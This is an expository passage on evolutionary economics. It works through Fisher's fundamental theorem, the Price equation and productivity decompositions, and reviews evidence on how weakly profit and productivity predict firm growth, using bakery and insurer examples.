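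Fisher used the word "environment" unusually broadly, to include the effects of genes in combination as well as the weather and crowding. His "genetic variance" is what biologists now call additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up a separate effect for each gene. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009), by Steven Frank, states explicitly that the theorem gives the change in fitness while the average effect of each gene stays constant.

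Price and Ewens both thought that the theorem, understood this way, was less important than Fisher had believed. Price's main objection was that the standard of fitness keeps changing. At each instant, selection improves a species for the conditions of the instant before, and mean fitness by any fixed standard may not rise at all. Ewens, whom Baez quotes, judged that the theorem has much less biological content than Fisher had claimed.

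Grafen (2018) disagrees in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. He divides the change in mean fitness into three parts: the separate effects of genes, the effects of gene combinations, and changes from one year to the next in the fitness that goes with each combination. He argues that the last part cannot count as selection because selection has no foresight. He also excludes the effects of gene combinations, because they can change a population's average even when all its members are equally fit. For example, if plants switch to fertilizing themselves, those with mixed gene pairs become rarer, and average height may change although no gene has done better than another. The remaining part, the separate effects of genes, is never negative, and Grafen regards it as the mathematical version of Darwin's claim that selection improves.

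One of Grafen's simulations resembles the town with constant bread sales. A favourable gene spreads from 40 to 58.5 percent of the population in five years while population size, and therefore mean fitness, stays constant. An observer who tracked only mean fitness would miss this selection. Frank (2011) takes a similar view in *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem*, comparing the theorem to a law of physics that isolates one force without predicting everything a system will do.

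Grafen has the better case for measuring selection, and Price for predicting mean fitness. Economists can avoid much of the dispute. Firms do not pair up and recombine their practices the way parents recombine genes, though a practice may well work only in combination with another. Price's shifting standard is a problem for growth rates, which depend on who the competitors are, but not for costs in cents or output in loaves per hour. If low-cost firms grow faster, selection lowers average unit cost even in a market that has stopped growing. The covariance rule for costs is therefore more useful to an economist than Fisher's original principle about fitness.

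### Which variance counts

Growth rates in a single year's accounts differ partly because of one-off events, such as one bakery winning a wedding contract or another losing a month's sales to a burst pipe. These events move market shares but are a poor guide to next year's growth, so a forecaster who put the whole variance into Fisher's formula would predict far too much change.

Split each firm's growth into a lasting part a_i and a part e_i that is luck, unrelated to the lasting part and drawn afresh each year. Selection changes the average of the lasting part at the expected rate

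Cov(a, a + e) = Var(a)

Luck drops out of the calculation because it favours strong and weak firms equally often. Suppose that yearly growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and that a tenth of the variance lasts. The full variance of 0.04 would imply that average growth rises by 4 points a year, but only the lasting variance of 0.004 counts, so average growth rises by 0.4 points. The minimum time for a practice to spread from 1 to 50 percent rises from about 7 years to about 22.

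Livestock breeders face the same problem when they breed from the cows that gave the most milk this year. The next generation inherits only part of the advantage, because some of those cows just had better pasture. In the breeder's equation, which García-Pintos relates to the speed limit, the response to selection is the covariance between the trait and fitness multiplied by the trait's heritability. For firms, the counterpart of heritability is the fraction of a difference between them that persists.

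Even lasting differences in growth may have nothing to do with the practice in question. A bakery next to a railway station may outgrow the others for decades however it takes its orders. For any practice, the variance of growth rates divides into two pieces:

Var(f) = p(1 − p) g² + variance among users and among non-users

Only the first piece changes the practice's share. In the three-bakery town, that piece makes up 82 percent of the variance when the practice is Fir's phone orders and about 1 percent when it is Elm's deliveries.

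The growth gap g can also be misleading. If well-run firms adopt a practice first, users will outgrow non-users even if the practice contributes nothing. The practice's share will rise for a while as those firms grow, but the gap will narrow once ordinary firms adopt it.

Averaging growth over several years removes only some of the luck. In the example with a standard deviation of 20 points, luck contributes 0.036 to the variance of yearly growth, and lasting differences contribute 0.004. Averaging over ten years cuts luck's contribution to 0.0036 but leaves that of the lasting differences unchanged. Luck therefore still accounts for nearly half of the variance in ten-year averages.

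## Separating selection from change inside firms: the Price equation

The covariance rule applies only when each firm's traits stay fixed. The Price equation also covers firms whose traits change, by adding a within-firm effect to the selection effect that the covariance rule measures.

George Price published the equation in 1970. He developed it for genetics but held that it applied to every kind of selection. According to Luna, de Souza Luz and colleagues (2015), economists began to use it only in the 2000s. Their paper, *Changes in labour productivity from an evolutionary perspective*, applies it to labour productivity in Brazilian manufacturing between 2007 and 2011. Andersen cites a remark by Metcalfe that evolutionary economists had been using the equation for years without realising it. Productivity researchers had independently arrived at very similar formulas.

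### Deriving the equation

Let w_i be the growth factor of firm i, which is one plus its growth rate. A firm that grows by 5 percent has w_i = 1.05. The share-weighted mean, W = Σ s_i w_i, is the growth factor of the whole market. With a prime for values at the end of the period, the exact replicator equation for firm i is

s_i′ = s_i w_i / W

Let z_i be any trait of the firm, and let Δz_i = z_i′ − z_i be the change in that trait inside the firm. The share-weighted mean goes from Z = Σ s_i z_i to Z′ = Σ s_i′ z_i′, so it changes by

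ΔZ = Σ s_i′ (z_i + Δz_i) − Σ s_i z_i

Grouping the terms that contain z_i gives

ΔZ = Σ (s_i′ − s_i) z_i + Σ s_i′ Δz_i

The first sum keeps every firm's trait at its old value and lets only the shares move. The second counts each firm's own change at its new share. Substituting the formula for the new share into both sums gives

ΔZ = Σ s_i (w_i/W − 1) z_i + Σ s_i (w_i/W) Δz_i

Because the share-weighted mean of w_i/W is 1, the first sum is a covariance. The second is a share-weighted mean, for which the usual symbol is E:

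ΔZ = Cov(w/W, z) + E[(w/W) Δz]

This is the Price equation. If no firm's trait changes, the second term is zero and the covariance rule remains. If the trait is the growth factor itself and stays fixed, the first term becomes Var(w)/W, which is Fisher's principle with yearly compounding.

The derivation assumes nothing about why firms grow or change. Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the second term includes everything the first leaves out, even lightning strikes. Andersen calls it the "innovation effect", but for firms it also includes imitation, forgetting and accidents.

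The index i always refers to a firm as it was at the start. Frank allows an entity at the end to have several ancestors, each credited with a fraction of it. Economists can treat mergers this way, crediting each original firm with part of the merged firm's sales. How they choose to divide those sales affects the size of the selection effect.

### A worked example

Three insurers, Gorse, Hazel and Ivy, let AI systems settle some claims without a human approving each one. In the table, an insurer's size is the number of claims it handles.

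| | Share at start | Growth factor | Share at end | Autonomous claims at start | Autonomous claims at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorse | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.474 | 10% | 20% |
| Hazel | 0.300 | 1.05 | 0.299 | 30% | 40% |
| Ivy | 0.200 | 1.20 | 0.227 | 80% | 85% |
| Market | 1 | 1.055 | 1 | 30% | 40.8% |

Autonomous claims rise from 30 to 40.8 percent of the market. The selection effect, in percentage points, is

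0.5 × (1.00/1.055 − 1) × 10 + 0.3 × (1.05/1.055 − 1) × 30 + 0.2 × (1.20/1.055 − 1) × 80 = 1.9

and the within-firm effect is

0.474 × 10 + 0.299 × 10 + 0.227 × 5 = 8.9

Selection accounts for less than a fifth of the rise, although Ivy outgrew Gorse by 20 percentage points. Gorse and Hazel still handle more than three-quarters of all claims, so a change in how they work has a large effect on the average.

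The difference is starker for a practice that a firm either uses or does not. Suppose that Birch Bakery starts baking twice a day, as Ash already does, in the year when Ash grows by 12 percent and Birch by 2 percent. The share of the practice rises from 30 to 100 percent. Selection accounts for 2 points of that rise and Birch's decision for the other 68.

Andersen also writes the selection effect as a slope times a variance. The slope, β, comes from fitting a straight line through the firms' growth factors, with each firm weighted by its share:

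Cov(w, z) = β Var(z)

Among the insurers, the variance of the autonomous percentage is 700 squared points and the covariance is 2.0, so β is about 0.0029. An insurer whose autonomous percentage is 10 points higher grows about 2.9 percentage points faster. Selection may be weak because the firms hardly differ or because their differences have little to do with growth, and the formula separates these two reasons.

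### Where each method puts the cross term

Economists who study productivity split its growth in much the same way, with z as the output a firm or plant gets from its inputs. Their methods differ mainly in how they treat firms whose share and productivity change at the same time. If a firm gains 2 points of share and also becomes more productive, part of its effect on average productivity exists only because both changed. The cross term, Σ Δs_i Δz_i, is the sum of this part over all firms.

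In *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) compare the main methods. Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992) weighted productivity change inside plants by starting shares and shifts in share by final productivity, so the cross term is part of reallocation. Griliches and Regev (1995) used averages of the starting and final values, which splits the cross term equally between the two components. Foster and colleagues prefer to report the cross term separately. The Price equation includes the cross term in change inside firms, because it weights that change by final shares.

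For the three insurers, the methods give these results in percentage points:

| Method | Change inside firms | Shifts in share | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | 8.86 | 1.90 | counted inside firms |
| Baily, Hulten and Campbell | 9.00 | 1.76 | counted with shifts in share |
| Griliches and Regev | 8.93 | 1.83 | half on each side |
| Foster and colleagues | 9.00 | 1.90 | −0.14 |

The cross term is negative because Ivy, the only insurer to gain share, improved by the fewest points. It is small here, but in real data it can be larger than the selection effect.

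Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes (1996) took a different approach, which compares two snapshots of the industry. In each year, the weighted average equals the plain average plus a term for how far the larger firms lie above or below the smaller ones:

Z = z̄ + Σ (s_i − s̄)(z_i − z̄)

Here s̄ and z̄ are unweighted averages. The insurers' unweighted average rises from 40 to 48.3 percent. The second term, which is negative because the largest insurer automates least, rises from −10 to −7.6.

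This method does not need accurate records of which firms entered or left, and it is less sensitive to one-off errors. However, a rise in the second term does not measure selection alone. About 0.7 points of its 2.4-point rise come from Gorse, the largest insurer, improving more than Ivy, and would have occurred even if no insurer's share had changed.

### Entry and exit

A firm that closes fits the Price equation easily, since its growth factor is zero and its loss of share belongs to the selection effect. A new firm has no starting value from which to measure a change, so entry needs a term of its own. Foster and colleagues use

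entry effect = Σ s_i′ (z_i′ − Z), summed over new firms

exit effect = −Σ s_i (z_i − Z), summed over firms that close

An entrant therefore raises the average only if it is above the industry's old average, and a closure raises it only if the closing firm was below that level. The effect of net entry is the sum of these terms.

Suppose a fourth insurer, Juniper, opens during the year, settles all its claims autonomously and ends with 5 percent of the market. Its entry adds 0.05 × (100 − 30) = 3.5 points. If the other three keep their sizes relative to one another, their selection and within-firm effects shrink by a twentieth, to 1.8 and 8.4 points. Juniper's entry then contributes nearly twice as much as selection among the older firms, and autonomous claims reach 43.7 percent of the market.

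Subtracting the old average, Z, prevents a false result. Many earlier studies left out Z and subtracted the productivity of closing plants from that of new ones, weighting each group by its market share. If every plant has a productivity of 100, new plants hold 12 percent of the market and closing plants held 13 percent, that method gives net entry an effect of −1, even though entry and exit did not change productivity.

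The length of the period also affects the results. In the American plant data that Foster and colleagues review, plants that close within a year account for about 2 percent of employment and new plants for about 1 percent. Over ten years, the figures are 28 and 26 percent. Net entry therefore tends to contribute little in studies of yearly changes and a lot in studies over longer periods. Over a decade, the entry term also includes what new plants have learned since they opened.

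### What the decompositions find

Foster and colleagues applied the methods to American manufacturing plants, using the Census of Manufactures for 1977 and 1987. They split each narrowly defined industry's productivity growth into its sources, then averaged the results across industries. Multifactor productivity, which compares output with a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials, grew by 10.2 percent over the decade. Output per hour of labour grew by 21.3 percent. The table gives the percentage of this growth from each source.

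| Measure and weights | Treatment of cross term | Inside plants | Shifts in share | Cross term | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor productivity, output shares | separate | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Multifactor productivity, output shares | split in half | 65 | 10 | | 25 |
| Output per hour, shares of hours worked | separate | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| Output per hour, shares of hours worked | split in half | 70 | 0 | | 30 |

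In the first row, the measured strength of selection depends heavily on how we classify the cross term, even for the same plants over the same decade. If we count it as change inside plants, as the Price equation does, surviving plants' own improvement accounts for 82 percent of growth and selection among them for −8 percent. If we count it with shifts in share, the figures become 48 and 26 percent.

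The sign of the cross term depends on whether plants are weighted by output or by hours. Plants whose output per hour rose tended to increase their output (a correlation of 0.47) but to cut their hours (−0.22). A plant that produces the same amount with fewer workers becomes more productive but loses labour share.

Errors in the data can have a similar effect. A plant that overstates its hours in one year will look larger and less productive than it is. When it reports correctly the next time, it will seem to have shrunk and become more productive. Overstated output makes a plant look both larger and more productive, which pushes the cross term upward when output sets the weights. Splitting the cross term in half reduces these distortions but hides real cases in which growth and improvement go together.

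Recessions change the results too. With the cross term kept separate, change inside plants accounted for −9 percent of multifactor productivity growth but 122 percent of growth in output per hour between 1977 and 1982, a period that ended in a severe recession. With the cross term split in half, the contribution of change inside plants to multifactor productivity growth ranged from about 50 percent in downturns to about 80 percent in upturns. Reallocation appears to contribute more in downturns, when weak plants shrink or close.

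Net entry's share of the decade's growth varied least, staying between 25 and 31 percent across the methods, measures and weights Foster and colleagues used. Plants that closed between 1987 and 1992 had produced only 13 percent of output in 1987, and plants that opened in that period produced 12 percent in 1992. But the new plants were about 7 percent more productive than the closed ones had been, while average productivity rose by only 3.3 percent over the period. Net entry accounted for about a third of that rise.

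Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the same method to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees: 15,371 in France, 7,296 in Germany, 10,428 in the UK and 3,049 in the US. They used data from 2000 to 2007 (2001 to 2007 for Germany), measured productivity as value added per employee, and weighted firms by employment. They split each year's change in productivity using averages, as Griliches and Regev did, and added up the results across years.

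In the median industry, shifts in share accounted for 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 6 percent in the UK, 9 percent in the US and −1 percent in Germany. Change inside firms accounted for nearly all the rest. Selection was no stronger in the US and the UK, where one might expect freer markets to reward good firms more. No industry stood out consistently across the four countries. In textiles, shifts in share contributed 57 percent of growth in France but a negative amount in the other three countries. In computers and electronics, they contributed 51 percent in the UK and −3 percent in Germany.

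These medians leave out entry and exit, because closed firms cannot be distinguished in the data from firms with missing accounts. The American sample also includes only listed firms. Because firms are weighted by employment, an insurer that automates, cuts staff and wins customers would lose share in these figures. Dosi and colleagues regard the term for shifts in share as an unsatisfactory measure of selection. They also test directly whether more productive firms grow faster, and again find a weak relationship.

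Even so, their medians are close to the zero that Foster and colleagues found for American plants when they treated the cross term the same way and used similar weights. Dosi and colleagues also cite studies of Canada and the UK in which shifts in share contributed negatively. Foster, Grim and colleagues later compared alternative approaches and found that reallocation played a significant role in productivity growth under all of them, although its size varied. The evidence suggests that selection among surviving firms contributes little to productivity growth over a few years, and that replacing old firms with new ones contributes much more over a decade.

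### An identity does not show causes

Like the replicator equation, the Price equation holds for any data, and its critics ask what anyone can learn from it. Frank believes he was the first to call it a "mathematical tautology", in 1995. He meant that it expresses a total in another form, as splitting a variance into parts does. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and co-authors later used the same words as a criticism. They compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one more goal than its opponent.

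A covariance between a trait and growth does not show that the trait causes growth. As *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* points out, both may have a common cause, such as good management at the firms that adopt a practice first.

Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, raises a more specific problem, which is that the slope, β, describes a trait's effect on growth only if that effect is linear. A straight line fits the three insurers well. But suppose that partial automation worked best, so that Hazel grew by 20 percent and Ivy by 5 percent. With the original shares, the slope would still be positive, with growth 0.7 points higher for every 10 more points of autonomous claims. If the shares were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the slope would be −1.6 points, even though each insurer's growth rate would be unchanged.

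Van Veelen treats a coefficient that shifts in this way as a sign that the analyst has chosen the wrong statistical model. The equation stays exact, but its slope no longer measures an effect. To show that exactness proves little, he builds an equally exact version from Planck's constant and the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest. He then derives a matching equation for each statistical model, including models with curved relationships and interactions between traits. The analyst chooses a model using ordinary statistical tests, then applies the matching equation.

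He also warns that complete data do not remove all uncertainty. If only a handful of children are born with a rare disorder, a doctor who knows what happened to each child still cannot estimate the next one's chances well. Likewise, records of every claim at all three insurers would show exactly how much the average changed, but three firms are too few to establish what automation does to growth.

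Misuse of the equation can lead to false conclusions. Biologists had used it to derive the claim that any model of selection between groups can be restated in terms of inclusive fitness, which credits an animal with its effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, a 2012 paper by van Veelen and three co-authors, presents a simple model that cannot be restated in this way.

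Frank replies that the covariance measures all of the change due to selection, whether the relationship between trait and growth is straight or curved. He is right, so the split into 1.9 and 8.9 points in the example is correct whatever causes growth. But van Veelen is right about the slope, because claiming that 10 more points of automation bring 2.9 points more growth requires a model that fits, enough firms to test it and a way to rule out common causes. Most productivity decompositions report only the split, so van Veelen's objection applies mainly to readers who treat the split as an explanation.

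### Predicting more than one step

The Price equation uses the covariance at the start of a period to give the new average at the end, but it does not give the new covariance, which a forecaster would need for the next period. In the second year, Ivy might grow by 20 percent again or not at all, and Gorse might automate much faster or stop.

Frank answers that this is true of any exact expression for total change that makes no further assumptions. Models that forecast many periods ahead need more assumptions at the outset, such as fixed growth rates. Van Veelen also thinks it a mistake to blame the equation, because the ability to forecast further ahead comes from the model combined with it.

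Andersen recommends the equation mainly for short periods, because the traits that help a firm grow can change as an industry fills up or as its customers and suppliers evolve. For example, the ability to expand quickly may help an insurer most while the market is young, but low costs may matter more once it is crowded.

Chance also causes problems in small populations. Van Veelen gives an example with two parents, one of which carries a gene. The carrier is equally likely to have one or three offspring, and the other parent is equally likely to have none or two. The expected rise in the gene's share is about 23 percentage points, but putting the expected values of average fitness and the slope into the Price equation gives only about 17. The equation holds exactly for each of the four possible outcomes but not for their averages. The discrepancy disappears in very large populations, but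 many industries have only a few large firms.

### When competition provokes the learning

The within-firm effect includes every improvement that firms make, including those they make because rivals are taking their customers. If Gorse automated only because it was losing business to Ivy, all of Gorse's progress would still be part of the within-firm effect. A small selection effect therefore does not show that competition has little influence.

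The American steel industry may be an example. In the 1970s and 1980s, production moved from large integrated mills to mini-mills. Many old plants closed, and many of the survivors retooled and shrank. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Foster and colleagues found that output per hour rose by 29.7 percent between 1977 and 1987, and that change inside surviving plants, weighted by their starting shares, accounted for 93 percent of the rise. The cross term was −23 percent because the plants that improved also cut their workforces. The mini-mills plausibly forced much of this retooling, but the decomposition cannot test that. Testing it would require comparing similar plants that faced stronger and weaker competition.

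The within-firm effect also includes some selection. An insurer that closes its worst office raises its average without any office improving. One can measure this selection by applying the Price equation again to the offices within the firm.

Defenders of the usual split can reply that learning under pressure is still learning. It is faster than selection, because a threatened firm can change a practice within a year, whereas selection takes effect only as other firms outgrow it. Unlike selection, it also works only if the threatened firm can recognize and copy what its rivals do well.

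## How profit turns into growth, and how weakly

A practice that lowers a firm's costs raises its market share only if the owner spends the savings on expansion, customers switch to the firm, or a rival closes. The small selection effects in the productivity data suggest that these things happen less often than theory assumes, and data on individual firms help to show where the link between lower costs and growth is weak.

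### Reinvested profit

In Nelson and Winter's models, firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. If a firm has a profit margin of m, reinvests a fraction r of its profit, and needs K dollars of equipment for each extra dollar of yearly sales, its sales grow at the rate rm/K. Ash Bakery made $30,000 on sales of $300,000, a margin of 10 percent, and put all the profit into a bigger oven. Its sales grew by $36,000, so K was about 0.83 and the growth rate was 0.10/0.83, or 12 percent.

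If firms that use a practice differ from the others only in their margins, the growth gap is

g = k (m_A − m_B), with k = r/K

where m_A is the margin of users and m_B that of non-users. The factor k is the number of points of yearly growth that come with each extra point of margin. At Ash it is 1.2. At Birch, whose owner withdrew the whole $105,000, it is zero, and Birch's 2 percent growth must have come from elsewhere, such as spare room in its ovens.

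Several things besides dividends lower k. Hiring and training cost money, and a firm often becomes less efficient while rapid growth strains its managers, which economists call the Penrose effect. Customers may take years to notice a better product, and new equipment stands idle in the meantime. Some owners do not want a bigger firm. The table shows the effect of a practice that raises margins by 10 points in an industry where K is 1. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

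| Condition | k | Growth gap | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reinvest all their profit | 1 | 10 points | 46 |
| Owners withdraw half of it | 0.5 | 5 points | 92 |
| A quarter of the rest goes on hiring, training and disruption | 0.375 | 3.75 points | 123 |
| Customers take up two-thirds of the new capacity | 0.25 | 2.5 points | 184 |
| Lenders match every dollar that firms retain | 0.5 | 5 points | 92 |

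With a margin advantage of 2 points instead of 10, all these times would be five times as long.

### Outside finance and lower prices

Loans raise k in the last row because they are proportional to retained profit. Investors who care more about prospects may finance a firm that loses money today and refuse a profitable one that has nowhere to expand. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) note in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* that the theory that profits pay for growth relies on imperfect capital markets. If every firm with a good project could borrow, its current profit would matter little. A low k can therefore mean that capital markets work well and selection acts on expected profit.

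A firm can also pass its cost advantage on to customers. If Ash saved 10 cents on a loaf it sells for a dollar, it could keep the price and earn 10 cents more per loaf, or charge 90 cents and earn the same per loaf as before. At the lower price, its profit per loaf would not show the advantage, and its growth would depend on how many customers switch, which the constant χ in the quasi-replicator represents.

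*A Theory of Profits fifty years on* revisits Adrian Wood's 1975 model, in which a firm chooses the profit margin that makes its sales grow fastest. Low prices, marketing and product improvement win customers but reduce the margin, and a firm whose margin is too low cannot pay for the capacity to serve those customers. Firms that try hardest to grow may therefore report modest profits, which weakens the statistical link between profit and growth even where competition is fierce.

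### Closure

An unprofitable firm may close, and its customers go to the firms that remain. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri studied this with a survey that followed independent American firms from their founding in 2004 until 2011. In a given year, 9.1 percent of the firms in the least productive fifth closed, compared with 4.3 percent in the most productive fifth. Closures alone thus gave the top fifth a lead over the bottom fifth of nearly 5 percentage points a year in number of firms, and probably a smaller lead in sales, since small firms closed more often.

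That comparison is between extremes. After Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri controlled for size, industry, state and year, doubling a firm's productivity lowered its yearly risk of closing by only about 10 percent, and its profit margin had no detectable effect. Productivity accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in closures. With more controls, it accounted for about 5 percent, while owners' characteristics such as age, education and experience accounted for about 11 percent.

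Nearly 29 percent of the firms that closed were among the most productive 40 percent. A partial explanation, from work by Javier Gimeno and co-authors that Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite, is that owners differ in how poor a performance they will accept before giving up. An owner may close a decent business because they have good job offers, or keep a poor one open for years because they love the work.

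Closures can also remove firms that might have improved. Bellone, Musso and Quéré (2006) found in *Productivity and Market Selection of French Manufacturing Firms in the Nineties* that market selection between 1990 and 2002 favoured more productive firms but was harsher on new firms than on mature ones. A small productivity disadvantage was enough to close a young firm.

### Does profit predict growth?

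Profits can lead to growth, but growth can also raise profits, as when a bakery sells more loaves and spreads its rent over more of them. In *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'*, Coad (2007) tried to separate these two effects using data on 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. The method, system GMM, uses a firm's own earlier figures to isolate the effect of one variable on another. Higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment but slower growth in value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs. The effect on sales was small. But growth had a strong effect on profits, which suggests that the gains from size outweigh the Penrose effect.

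Coad concluded that evolutionary models would do better to treat profit rates and growth rates as completely independent. He later studied French manufacturers in *Exploring the processes of firm growth* (2010) and found that employment tends to grow first, then sales, then profits. After profits rise, sales and employment grow little further.

Bottazzi and colleagues examined the links from productivity to profit to growth. They used data on Italian firms from 1991 to 2004 and French firms from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees, and analysed each of several dozen narrow industries separately. They measured productivity as value added per employee and profitability as the gross operating margin on sales. Their regressions gave each firm its own constant, so the estimates came from comparing a firm with itself in different years.

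More productive firms earned higher margins. Productivity accounted for an average of 35 percent of the variance in margins in Italy and 42 percent in France. But when Bottazzi and colleagues plotted growth against productivity or margins, the lines were nearly flat, so the weak step is the one from profit to growth.

They estimate that productivity and profitability each explain roughly 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth, a figure that later papers repeat but that is too low. They square the slope, multiply it by the variance of productivity or profitability, and divide by the variance of growth. The result is already a share of the total variance, but they treat it as a share of the explained variance and scale it down further. For Italian meat producers, this reduces 4.8 percent to 1 percent. Without the extra step, the averages across industries are 12 to 13 percent for productivity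 and 7 to 10 percent for profitability.

The slopes in the same regressions give a rough estimate of k. In yearly data, the median industry's slope of growth on margin is about 0.7 in Italy and 0.8 in France. When Bottazzi and colleagues averaged both variables over periods of four or five years, the medians fell to about 0.3 and 0.45. The yearly slopes are probably too high, because a good year raises sales and margins together. If k is 0.3 to 0.45, a practice with a 10-point margin advantage grows 3 to 4.5 points a year faster and takes roughly 100 to 150 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market.

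Even these estimates require caution, because they measure how a firm's growth changes when its margin rises above its usual level, whereas selection depends on lasting differences between firms.

### Productivity levels and productivity changes

In the four-country study of manufacturers discussed earlier, Dosi and colleagues also accounted for those lasting differences by adding each firm's average productivity to the regression. This way, a firm that was always more productive and always grew faster would count as evidence of selection. In the median industry, productivity then explained 19 percent of the variance in sales growth in France, 18 percent in Germany, 14 percent in the UK and 15 percent in the US.

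Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. Growth was about 0.2 points higher for each 1 percent rise in this year's productivity and about 0.2 points lower for each 1 percent rise in last year's. A firm that becomes 10 percent more productive therefore grows about 2 points faster in that year. If it stays 10 percent more productive, the two effects cancel the next year and it grows no faster than before.

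This is a serious problem for the quasi-replicator, which predicts that firms with a lasting productivity advantage will grow faster every year until they dominate. In these data, the advantage produces a single increase in size. If firms using a practice had 1 percent of the market and the practice made them 50 percent more productive, their share would rise to about 1.08 percent and stay there. The pattern looks more like Melitz's equilibrium model.

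Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found the same pattern among 863 new American firms, including many in services. To calculate each variable's share of the explained variance, they removed the variables from the regression one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged the loss of fit from removing each one.

| Share of growth variance explained by | Profitability | Productivity | Productivity level alone |
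|---|---|---|---|
| Bottazzi and colleagues: Italy and France | 7–10% | 12–13% | not separated |
| Dosi and colleagues: France, Germany, UK and US | not tested | 14–19% | near 0 |
| Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri: new American firms | 1.4% | 19–21% | 0.1% |

In the earlier work they list, all nine studies that regress growth on productivity found a positive relationship. Of the 13 studies of profitability, six found little or no effect, six found a positive effect, and one, of South Korean companies, found a negative effect among young firms.

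Even the effect of productivity changes on growth is probably overstated, because growth can also raise measured productivity. If a bakery wins a wedding contract and serves it with its existing staff, its sales and value added per employee both rise, although the staff are no better at baking. Dosi and colleagues tested whether past growth predicts productivity and found no general sign that it does, but this test cannot detect an effect within a single year.

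Among the new American firms, the risk of closing, unlike growth, depended on how productive a firm was, and changes in productivity made almost no difference. A lasting productivity advantage seems to help a firm survive without making it keep growing. This fits the finding that replacing old plants with new ones matters more over a decade than shifts in share among survivors.

### How much variance does selection need?

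Selection can be fast even when it explains only a small share of the variance in growth. Luck can account for most of the variation in any single year, while a small lasting advantage decides the outcome over fifty years. In the French industries that Dosi and colleagues studied, growth rates had a standard deviation of about 20 points. The table assumes that a lasting trait explains a given share of that variance, and that a practice moves its users from one standard deviation below the average in that trait to one above.

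| Variance explained by the lasting trait | Growth gap | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15.5 points | 30 |
| 5% | 8.9 points | 51 |
| 1% | 4.0 points | 115 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 points | 363 |

Changes in productivity account for almost all of the 14 to 19 percent of variance explained. Lasting differences in productivity levels, on which the replicator depends, account for some of the smallest shares in the table. If they explained even 5 percent of the variance, selection would be fairly quick.

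### Noise, rivals and prices

Firms' growth rates are noisy. Paul Geroski's survey *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice* concludes that most econometric work is consistent with random growth. Bottazzi and colleagues estimate that only 17 to 19 percent of a firm's growth advantage in one year carries over to the next, whereas differences in productivity carry over almost completely. If growth consisted of a fixed part for each firm plus luck, the fixed part would make up about a fifth of the variance, so no lasting trait could explain more than that.

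Averaging over several years does not make selection easier to see, even though luck of this kind hides selection without slowing it and should average out. When Dosi and colleagues compared averages over three or four years, productivity explained 10 to 15 percent of the variance, no more than in yearly data. In Bottazzi and colleagues' multi-year averages, its share fell to about 4 percent, although their method excludes lasting differences between firms. Slow selection may still go undetected in short panels, since even 16 years is brief compared with a takeover time of a century.

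A more promising explanation is that the regressions compare firms that are not rivals. Dosi and colleagues point out that a small Fiat does not compete with an Audi, or an Audi with a Ferrari, though all three belong to the car industry. Each part of the market has its own typical productivity, so comparing levels across the industry reveals little about who will win customers from whom. But if Fiat becomes more productive, it can still win customers from other makers of small cars. This would explain why firms' growth is related to changes in their productivity but not to its level.

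This explanation has some direct support. In a study cited by Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, Uwe Cantner, Jens Krüger and René Söllner measured the fitness of each compact car model in Germany from its price and four product characteristics, and found that market shares moved as replicator dynamics predict. But Bottazzi and colleagues still found almost flat lines in industries much narrower than the car industry as a whole, though a category such as machine tools also contains many separate markets. If this explanation is right, selection is strong, but only among products that customers regard as alternatives.

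Value added per employee is also an imperfect measure of efficiency because it rises both when a firm makes more loaves per hour and when it charges more for each loaf. Bottazzi and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson that separates physical productivity from the ability to charge high margins and finds that the two tend to move in opposite directions. An efficient bakery with low prices can then look no more productive than a wasteful one with high prices, so selection for efficiency could be stronger than the standard measure suggests.

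Reported profits predict growth even less well than productivity does. Markets may still select for profitability rather than productivity, since profitability includes the ability to charge more, as Ash might for fresh evening bread. But this can be true only if accounting profit is a poor measure of a firm's real advantage, which is possible when growing firms spend heavily on marketing and keep prices low.

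### Firms that depend on their partners

Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini simulated value chains in which selection acts on the cost of the whole chain, so selection can look weak in data on single firms.

Suppose each bakery has its own mill, and flour makes up 20 percent of the cost of a loaf. The mills' costs and the bakeries' other costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Measured as a share of the cost of a loaf, the standard deviation is 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent for flour and 0.8 × 10 = 8 percent for everything else. Since variances add, the mills account for 4/(4 + 64), or about 6 percent, of the variance in the cost of a loaf. If growth depended only on that cost, selection among the bakeries would be perfect, but a regression of growth on the mills' costs alone would explain only about 6 percent of the variance in growth.

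In this case, selection can be strong even when the results for individual firms are weak. Those weak results still matter for judging how fast a practice spreads among mills, because a practice that cuts a mill's costs by 10 percent cuts the price of a loaf by only 2 percent.

### Has the link weakened?

Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite research by Ryan Decker and co-authors on American firms between 1981 and 2010. Growth responded to productivity throughout, but the response weakened from the early 2000s, especially among young high-tech firms. In Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri's own sample, changes in productivity likewise explained less of the variance in growth among high-tech firms (11 percent) than among the others (20 percent).

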